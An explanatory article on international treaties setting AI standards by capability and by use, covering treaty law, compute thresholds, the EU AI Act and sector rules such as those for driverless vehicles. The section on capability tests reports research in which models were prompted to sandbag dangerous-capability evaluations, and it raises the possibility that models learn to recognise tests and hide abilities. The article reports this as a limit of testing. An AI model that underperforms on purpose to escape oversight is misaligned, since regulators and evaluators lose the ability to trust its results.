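# International treaties that set AI standards by capability and by use

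## Treaties, standards and the bodies that make them

International standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are requirements that states agree to apply to AI systems. States can write these standards into a treaty or give an international body the power to set them. A treaty can vary its rules by capability, with stricter rules for more capable systems, or by use, with different rules for systems that diagnose patients, steer trucks or select military targets.

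The case for international standards begins with the fact that national laws govern a technology used across borders. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that a handful of countries develop the most advanced systems, but that borders do little to limit access to many models. It also described large jurisdictions taking different approaches: the European Union (EU) was adopting binding rules that tighten with risk, China had binding rules aimed mainly at controlling information, the United States relied mostly on voluntary commitments by companies, and India had yet to settle its approach. Although the details have changed since 2024, a company that sells one model in all four places still answers to four sets of rules, and a country with careful rules is still affected by what other countries allow.

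Common rules are harder to write for general-purpose AI models because each model can perform a wide range of tasks and other companies can build it into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The developer trains the model, and the deployer uses a system built on it. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, uses slightly different terms. Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a model or system and markets it under their own name, so one product can have two providers, one for the model and one for the system around it.

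Suppose a company in one country trains a general-purpose model. A medical software firm in a second country builds it into a triage tool, which reads a nurse's notes on each arriving patient and ranks the patients by urgency. A hospital in a third country installs the tool and so becomes its deployer. Anyone with an ordinary subscription to the same model can also ask it for help breaking into a computer network.

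A model can gain that last ability without its developer aiming for it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, thinks skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. This skill can improve a lot from one model to the next. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models for security risks, compared two OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top "Elite" class. If the software firm moved its triage tool from the older model to the newer one, the hospital would probably notice better triage but not the greater skill at cyberattacks.

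The triage tool and the model beneath it pose two separate dangers. The tool may rank a patient with an early heart attack too low, which would be dangerous even if the model were mediocre. Somebody may also use the model to attack a network, whether or not any hospital ever bought the tool. Later sections return to this example because a rule that deals well with one danger can do nothing about the other.

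### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. The United Nations counts 119 parties to the convention. The United States is not one of them because it signed in 1970 but never ratified. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* says the convention largely codified rules that states already accepted as customary law, so states outside it generally follow them too.

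States begin a treaty by negotiating a text, which they then adopt. All of them must consent to its adoption, unless they meet at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough. Voting for the text does not bind a state to the treaty, and in most large treaties signing it does not either. However, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

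Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory consents to be bound by a treaty. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it will need. A state that did not sign can usually accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

Even then the treaty may not be in force. Most treaties with many members take effect once a fixed number of states have ratified, and some also require ratification by a particular group of states. This choice could matter a good deal for AI. If a treaty required ratification by every state that hosts a frontier developer, it could never bind only states without such developers, but any one of the host states could prevent it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which requires ratification by 44 named states, opened for signature in 1996 and is still not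 in force.

A party is a state or organisation that has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force. News reports can easily blur the difference between signatories and parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU, so the only AI treaty open for signature did not yet bind anyone.

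Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, and they may not use their national law to excuse a failure to do so. A state is therefore in breach if its parliament refuses to pass a statute that an AI treaty requires. The treaty binds the state but ordinarily not companies, so it would affect the developer in the triage example only through some country's law.

States can also join a treaty without accepting all of it by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for the state making it. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. If state A reserves against a rule, A's treaty partners are released from that rule to the same extent in their dealings with A. A state that raises no objection within twelve months normally counts as having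 accepted the reservation. In a graded treaty, a state might try to accept the rules on medical AI and reserve against those on frontier models. Drafters who want states to accept both sets of rules together would have to ban reservations or list the few they allow.

States sometimes attach a declaration instead, which only clarifies how they read the treaty or mean to apply it. When Norway signed the Council of Europe convention, for instance, it declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to private actors.

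Drafters can also deal with disagreement by splitting the treaty up. A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the detail to later instruments. A protocol is a further treaty, ratified separately, that adds specific duties. According to the UN guide, this can create a "two-tier system" in which some parties take on more duties than others. A technical annex holds details such as lists or limits, and parties can often change it by a simpler procedure than the main text requires. An AI treaty might put a general duty to test dangerous models in the convention, duties for medical systems in a protocol, and the numerical limits in an annex.

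### Declarations, recommendations and technical standards

Much of what governments have agreed about AI is not legally binding. In February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). The United States and China both joined (Fortune, 2026). The declaration contained no concrete commitments. States did not have to ratify it, and ignoring it would not breach a treaty.

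Calling a text a "declaration" does not determine whether it is legally binding. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that helps to codify international law, is drafting guidance on how to tell a treaty from a non-binding agreement. As chair of its drafting committee, Fife (2026) presented the work so far in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. The test is whether the participants had a common intention to be legally bound. A disclaimer of legal force in the text is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not, but other clauses may contradict it. If the text is silent, the answer depends on all the evidence together, including how the participants behaved afterwards.

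Lawyers are careful about labels because a document's title does not determine whether it is a binding treaty. In 2017 the International Court of Justice held that a "memorandum of understanding" between Somalia and Kenya was a binding treaty. In 2025 it held that a document titled "convention", which Gabon relied on against Equatorial Guinea, was not a treaty with the force of law.

A recommendation is also non-binding, but it comes from an international organisation and addresses that organisation's members. The leading AI example is the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, adopted in 2021 by the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency. A recommendation has more institutional weight than a summit text because the organisation has staff who can follow up on it.

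The Carnegie Endowment paper argued that negotiating and ratifying treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and that progress would at first depend on non-binding texts. This forecast of the order of events has held up fairly well. It is a weaker argument for stopping at non-binding texts, because a graded standard burdens particular companies in particular countries, and a government has less reason to impose that burden if its rivals can drop the same promise whenever they like. Those who prefer non-binding texts can reply that governments make such promises more readily and can revise them more easily as the technology changes.

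People use "standard" for both technical standards and treaty standards, which often causes confusion. A technical standard is a specification issued by a standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and is voluntary unless a law makes it binding. For example, in 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company can follow it and pay an auditor to certify that it does, without any state's consent. A treaty standard is a requirement for AI systems set in a treaty or by a body that a treaty empowers.

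### Three ways of making an international rule

States can agree on the text of a standard themselves, as they did in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which lists chemicals that damage the ozone layer and limits their production and consumption. Every party has then consented to the actual rule, but reaching agreement takes longer because diplomats have to negotiate the technical content as well as the principle.

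A treaty can empower a body to make rules. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts safety standards for civil aviation. States consent once to the procedure and may later face rules they would not have written.

A standards organisation can write specifications that laws later cite. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the IEC 60601 series of safety specifications for electrical medical equipment, and national regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration recognise them as a way of showing that a device is safe. This approach brings in engineers who know the products. Many have that knowledge because they work for the manufacturers, so one might hesitate to let them decide how much risk a patient should bear.

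A treaty can divide the work of setting AI standards among states, a treaty body and a standards organisation. For example, states might agree that hospitals need safe triage tools, let the treaty body decide which tools need outside testing, and leave the test methods to the standards organisation.

### What triggers a stricter duty, and who decides

Any graded treaty has to say what triggers a stricter duty. One candidate is the effort that went into the model. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train it, and the unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a single multiplication. (It is a count of operations. Confusingly, "FLOPS" with a capital S usually means operations per second, a measure of how fast a computer runs.) A common rule of thumb for today's language models is

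training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the fragments of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ / 10 × 10 = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

 The two tens cancel, which leaves 6 × 1.5 = 9 and an exponent of 11 + 13 = 24.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission says this threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far. A compute threshold measures capability only indirectly, through the computation used in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with thresholds based directly on tested capability.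 When a model exceeds one, the company must tighten its security and its controls on deployment.

Treaties could instead set standards by use, as national rules mostly do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. This evidence is limited because the EU, Brazil and Taiwan account for more than half of the prohibitions on uses, and the mapping leaves out the United States and China.

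The same paper argues that a regulator can test a capability before release but can enforce rules on uses only after someone has misbehaved. That is largely true of prohibitions, but not of all use-based rules. Medical regulators routinely examine a device for its declared purpose before anyone may sell it, and they could examine the triage tool in the same way. They cannot examine undeclared uses in advance, such as an attacker's.

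A treaty must also say who sets the threshold, who updates it when it goes out of date, and who judges whether a particular model has crossed it. At present developers do all three under their own frameworks, while in the EU legislators chose the compute threshold.

The trigger a treaty uses limits who can decide whether a model meets it. States can write a compute threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP into the treaty themselves, and anyone with accurate records of the training run can check it. But if the trigger is the ability to give serious help to someone attacking a hospital's network, someone has to design the test, run it and decide what counts as serious. States will want to know who employs the testers before they agree to be bound by the result.

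## Setting rules by how capable a system is

A treaty that sets stricter rules for more capable systems needs a measurable threshold. The four main candidates are the compute used to train a model, its test results, an estimate of the harm it might cause, and how it compares with the best models at the time. The same model can be above the threshold on some of these measures and below it on others.

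Developers calculate training compute from their own records, usually starting before the run because they have to book the chips in advance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that EU and US rules had relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to confirm them. A developer can misjudge whether a model crosses a compute threshold by wrongly estimating how much of its chips' capacity the run will use, or by leaving a stage of training out of the total.

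A capability threshold is a level of tested ability. The developer, a government institute or an outside firm gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and records how often it succeeds. A dangerous model can score below the threshold if the testers give up too early, and a harmless one can score above it if the test questions leaked into its training data and it memorised the answers.

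A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Whoever estimates these, at present mostly the developer, has to consider how many attackers would use the model, how skilled they are and how well their targets can defend themselves. A developer can therefore measure its model's capabilities perfectly and still be wrong about the risk.

A system's distance from the frontier depends on how it compares with other models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose system as frontier if it trails the best ones by at most twelve months across a range of general benchmarks. Anyone with access to the models can run the benchmarks, but the result depends on what rivals have released, so a developer can misjudge its position even if it has assessed its own model correctly. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised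 model with one dangerous skill might score too poorly on general benchmarks to count. A model that could help someone attack a hospital's network when it was released may also drop out of scope thirteen months later, even though it can still help with such an attack.

### Counting the operations

The rule of thumb in the previous section is usually written C = 6ND, with N for parameters and D for training tokens. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token: two when the model processes the token, and four when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

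C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but below the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's 2025 frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) restrict the formula to some "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a developer that put the full number into the formula would overstate its compute. Counting only the tokens from the first, largest stage of training would understate it.

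Developers can also estimate computation from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time in use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak they reach. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 20 million chip-hours, or about 53 days on 16,000 chips. An inspector with the model's design and the data centre's records could check one estimate against the other.

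A compute threshold also needs a rule for which operations count. The Commission generally wants providers to include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and artificial data that anyone can download.

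The Commission accepts estimates that, as far as the provider can judge, are within 30% of the true figure. An honest developer whose model is near the EU threshold could therefore miss its duty to notify. The 100-billion-parameter model in the previous section came to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. If the true figure were 30% higher, it would be 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

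### How the EU's presumption works

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU classifies general-purpose models by whether they have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that passes the compute threshold is only presumed to have them, and its provider may try to rebut that presumption.

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to make an estimate before a large training run starts, so a notification may be due before the model exists. The provider can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

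The burden of proof falls on the provider. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, along with details such as the model's size and the tools it will use. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing a risk that still exists. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. The provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

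The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, but must give new reasons.

The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model could probably best argue that other companies' models are far more advanced. The Commission judges "most advanced" by comparison with competing models at the time of notification, not by a fixed level of capability. If the leading models are far enough ahead, the argument might succeed even for a model with 3.6 times the threshold compute, though the Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

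A company that modifies another company's model can come under the same rules. The medical software firm in the triage example would probably fine-tune the general-purpose model on nurses' notes. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, the guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, a third would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than fine-tuning on a few million notes would need.

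### Limits in the treaty proposals

Some authors want a treaty to prohibit training above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of checking them. Four set numerical limits: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The last column of the table shows how each limit applies to the 400-billion-parameter model.

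| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Regulated above (FLOP) | Kind of regulation | Model of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Monitoring | Prohibited |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No limit given | None given | Prohibited |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence | Needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence | Needs a licence |

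The strictest prohibition, proposed by Scher and colleagues, starts at a tenth of the compute at which the EU begins to ask for risk assessments. They want to stop the development of more capable general-purpose models, and their agreement would also restrict research that makes training cheaper. Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, would let developers continue under licence up to a hundred times the EU threshold, which is a thousand times the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

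Both licensing proposals also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ operations per second for Miotti and colleagues and 10²⁰ for Aguirre. A training run would take about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at the lower cap and almost four months at the higher one. A speed cap would therefore give inspectors some time to notice a forbidden run before it finished.

### The case against a fixed compute limit

A number in a treaty keeps its meaning only if three premises hold:

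1. A given ability goes on costing about the same amount of training compute.
2. Models gain their abilities in training, and not from extra compute when they run.
3. The count for each model includes all the compute behind its abilities.

Critics have good arguments against each of them.

Training has become cheaper very quickly. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If the yearly factor is r, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / rᵗ after t years. It will need only 10²⁵ when rᵗ = 10, which gives

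t = 1 / log₁₀ r.

For r = 3 the answer is 2.1 years. For r = 60 it is 0.56 years, or just under seven months.

Even 2.1 years is short for a treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention had only one ratification about 25 months after it opened for signature. The estimates also vary, so drafters could write a schedule of falling limits into the text but would not know how fast the limits should fall.

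The second premise fails because a developer can increase a model's ability by using more compute when it runs. The model can produce many answers and select the best, or work through a longer chain of reasoning. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The EU threshold and the revoked 2023 US order, which set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, both ignored compute used at run time.

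Barnett's partial answer is that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of run-time compute, only large data centres can supply that compute, and a treaty that limits training would have to monitor those centres anyway.

Distillation is the clearest problem for the third premise. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "parent", and the student picks up much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute that trained the parent doesn't count toward the student's total, so a student that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold even if its parent took 10²⁶. But a developer that builds directly on an existing model's parameters has to include the compute that produced them. A treaty could count the parent's compute for distilled models too, but then a tiny model that runs on a phone might face the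 same duties as the most powerful model in the world.

All of these objections imply that a fixed limit ends up too high, but European governments have mostly complained that it is too low. Bertuzzi (2025), writing for the news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher limit to ease the burden on local firms. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari's hardware paper, which means a tenfold rise in 20 months. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the limit within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The legal text of July 2026 still sets the limit at 10²⁵.

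The two complaints are compatible because they assume different purposes for the limit. A limit that marks a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one that marks the leading models has to rise as their developers use more compute. The EU's legal definition concerns the most advanced models, so a higher limit would be consistent with it. Barnett is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe, and those do not become safer just because better ones exist. If a treaty did not make the purpose of its limit clear, parties could propose opposite amendments, each with a sound argument.

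### Compute as a first filter

Many defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this, but think a threshold should only determine which models need testing. Compute works for this because developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test, and because a threshold spares small developers the cost of an assessment. Ansari considers training limits inadequate on their own but useful for this purpose.

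Experts seem to lean the same way, without much enthusiasm. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports the views of 166 people who responded between mid-September and mid-October 2024. The survey team had invited 379 people: 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them.

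| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| Compute should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be training compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |
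| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The statement in favour of compute thresholds divided respondents the most. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on the use of compute as a filter, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Companies would bear the cost of the extra scrutiny, which may explain part of the gap.

The survey is a weak guide to what states would sign. Nearly half of the respondents who gave a location were in the United States or the United Kingdom, and Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. The answers are also two years old. Still, the respondents included people from government, business, universities and civil society, and hardly any wanted companies to set the limits alone.

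The filter argument is stronger for false alarms than for misses. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests. That is tolerable, and regulators can reduce the burden with quick exemptions, an option that Brundage and colleagues discuss. If the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody has to test it. Cheaper training, run-time compute and distillation all produce misses, so a treaty that used compute as a filter would also need a way to cover models below the threshold, such as the Commission's power to designate them.

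The filter argument does not support a prohibition, because no testing follows a prohibition. Supporters of prohibitions reply that testing comes too late. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. A state known to have a dangerous model may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. If Barnett is right, a treaty has to apply before anyone can test the model, and compute is one of the few things anyone can measure that early.

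### What a capability test can establish

A capability threshold avoids the problem of proxies because it is based on the dangerous ability itself. But a model's failure in a test proves much less than its success. A model that does not break into a practice network, for example, may still be able to, because the testers may not have found a way to get it to. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats test results as lower bounds on what a model can do.

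How hard testers try can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into the practice network on each independent attempt. Testers who allow only one attempt will see it fail 80% of the time, but those who allow ten have about an 89% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A real attacker can keep trying for as long as they have the time and money. Two states could apply the same threshold to the same model in good faith and reach opposite results, unless the treaty also fixed the number of attempts, the tools and the budget.

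Models may also do worse on a test than they could. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models of the time to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary tests. A developer could use this method to stay under a threshold. A model might also underperform without instruction if it had learned to recognise tests and avoid their consequences. Testers can sometimes recover a hidden ability by training the model further on the task, but that requires deep access, and most outside assessors work with public information and products.

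"Uplift" studies measure how much a model helps people by having one group attempt a task with the model and another attempt it with other tools, such as an internet search. The result depends heavily on what the second group may use. If it may use last year's models, a new model will seem to add little, even if the old and new models have together made a dangerous task much easier than it was without them. A treaty would have to specify this baseline, and probably keep it fixed as weaker models spread.

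Respondents to the Oxford survey supported capability thresholds, but they agreed just as strongly (1.21) that the limits of current tests make these thresholds hard to set and apply. The Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first and plans to take this into account in enforcement.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess frontier models. They knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. A treaty between the United States and China could set a capability threshold straight away, but each side would have little reason to trust the other's test results until both countries' models went through comparable tests.

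### Agreeing on abilities and on acceptable risk

States would also have to agree on which abilities count. They made a start in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the signatories agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including the point at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards. The statement singled out the ability to help non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight, for example by deception or self-replication. The United States signed the statement, but China, which attended the summit, did not.

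Neither of these abilities covers an attack on a hospital's network, but developers' own thresholds often do. At the next summit, in Paris, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, brought together people from AI companies, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the meeting. Participants noted that developers often set capability thresholds for three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and autonomy. Some participants warned against holding every area to the same standard, since cybercrime has a long record and autonomous AI does not. There were also warnings about groupthink.

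Aviation shows what a risk threshold could look like. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants in Paris doubted that frontier AI could have a similar number, because the systems are new, keep changing, have few recorded accidents and do many different things. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. This is a fair reply to the point about novelty but a weaker one to the point about generality, because a reactor has one main function and an operator can count the hours it runs. A model that writes poems, reads nurses' notes and looks for software flaws has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour.

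The meeting ended without agreement on a shared limit. The organisers listed open questions, including which measurement methods to use for each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one.

Caputo and colleagues, who reported on a similar meeting in Oxford, suggest dealing with incomplete knowledge by sorting systems into tiers according to the likelihood and severity of harm, with safeguards for each tier fixed in advance. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They think numerical estimates are most realistic for cyberattacks, because companies already report incidents and because minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones. For risks that are hard to quantify, they would use written scenarios, and where those fail, tiers of capability. So the risks that are hardest to estimate, such as loss of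 control over an AI system, might still be governed by a capability threshold.

Choosing between 1% and 5% is a political decision. Caputo and colleagues observe that, without regulation, frontier companies make it themselves. The Oxford respondents preferred panels of governments, companies, researchers and affected people (1.08) and were mildly opposed to governments deciding alone (−0.42). Under a treaty, however, governments would have to agree on the level, or at least on the procedure for choosing it.

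Whether a model crosses a risk threshold also depends on how people can access it. An attacker can do little with a model offered only inside a triage tool that ranks patients, but the same model carries a much higher risk of cyberattack if the developer sells subscriptions to anyone. Its training compute and its score in a well-run test would be the same in both cases.

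## Setting rules by what a system is used for

A use-based rule applies to a system because of what people use it for, whatever its capability. A rule on triage tools would treat a tool built on a frontier model the same as one built on a simple scoring formula. Regulators would have to find out how well the tool ranks patients, but not everything the model can do. They would also have to identify the tool's use, and "use" can mean at least three things.

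Intended use is the purpose that the provider declares. The EU's AI Act calls it the "intended purpose" and takes it from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that is likely enough that the provider should plan for it. Actual use is what people do with the system.

The triage tool's intended use might be to suggest an order for seeing patients, with a nurse making the final decision. It is foreseeable that a tired nurse will accept the order without checking it. The hospital's actual use may include something the provider never considered, such as using the rankings to decide how many nurses to employ.

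A rule based on intended use lets a regulator act before anyone sells the tool, but it also lets the provider influence which rules apply through how it describes the tool. A rule based on actual use avoids this problem, but the regulator has to find out how the tool is being used through logs, inspections or complaints.

### Prohibited and high-risk uses in the EU

The AI Act prohibits some uses outright. Nobody may use AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, to exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, or to give people social scores that lead to unjustified treatment. The Act also forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime from their profile alone, scraping images indiscriminately to build face databases, and inferring someone's race, religion or politics from their biometric data. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few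 purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Amendments in 2026 also banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition shows how a use-based rule works. Employers and schools may not use software that infers emotions from people's faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use the same software on its customers, although the Act classifies that use as high-risk.

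A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs a check by an outside body before sale under certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices or lifts. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it does only a minor task, such as sorting documents, unless it profiles people.

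The triage tool would probably qualify both ways, because it is medical software that needs an outside check and Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients. The general-purpose model it is built on does not qualify either way.

The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, apart from the recent addition. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. At the end of 2026, the triage tool therefore must comply with medical device law but not yet with the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

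Some of the coming duties fall on the deployer, who knows more than the provider about how the system is used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment that certain deployers of listed systems must make from December 2027. These deployers include public bodies, so a public hospital would have to assess the triage tool before using it, send the results to the national authority, and update the assessment if relevant circumstances changed. If the hospital began using the tool's rankings to plan staffing, it would probably have to revise its answers, even if the provider had not changed the instructions.

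### Rules from bodies with a single domain

Outside the EU, most work on binding rules for uses of AI takes place in treaty bodies that each deal with one industry or activity. Three of these bodies adopted rules on AI within about six weeks in May and June 2026, while talks on weapons continued.

| Domain | Text | Legal force | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | UN Regulation 185 | Binds the parties that apply it | Adopted in June; probably in force from early 2027 |
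| Driving | UN Global Technical Regulation | Supporters must consider it for national law | Adopted in June |
| Shipping | Code for autonomous ships | Voluntary | In effect since 1 July |
| Platform work | ILO Convention 193 | Binds states that ratify | Adopted in June; not in force |
| Weapons | Agreed "elements" of an instrument | None | Talks extended to 2028 |

### Automated driving

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members come from all over the world. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the forum's new rules as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Manufacturers had good reason to want global rules because they feared that a vehicle developed for one market could be blocked from others, according to CTV News' *First global rules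 adopted for self-driving cars*. Few other AI rules are backed by both the US and China, which ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists as supporters along with Canada, the EU, Japan and the UK.

The forum adopted two texts because countries regulate vehicles under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other parties that apply the same regulation must accept its approval. Regulation 185 falls under this agreement. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which does not require parties to accept each other's approvals. A party that votes for a global technical regulation under that agreement must start its national procedure for adopting it, but does not have to finish. An American manufacturer would still certify its own cars under American law.

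Regulation 185 will probably take effect in early 2027, because the 1958 agreement gives parties six months to object to a new regulation. Press reports give a start date of late July 2026, which is hard to reconcile with that period.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises what a manufacturer has to do. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning an organised way of finding and fixing hazards, and test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must use the results to build a "safety case", and after launch it must keep monitoring its vehicles and reporting problems.

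A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Suppose a carmaker claims its car can respond safely when a child runs out between parked vans at night. The company might simulate thousands of versions of the scene, repeat some of them on a track with a dummy, and use road data to show the simulations are realistic. An assessor can challenge any step, for example by asking whether the simulations included rain.

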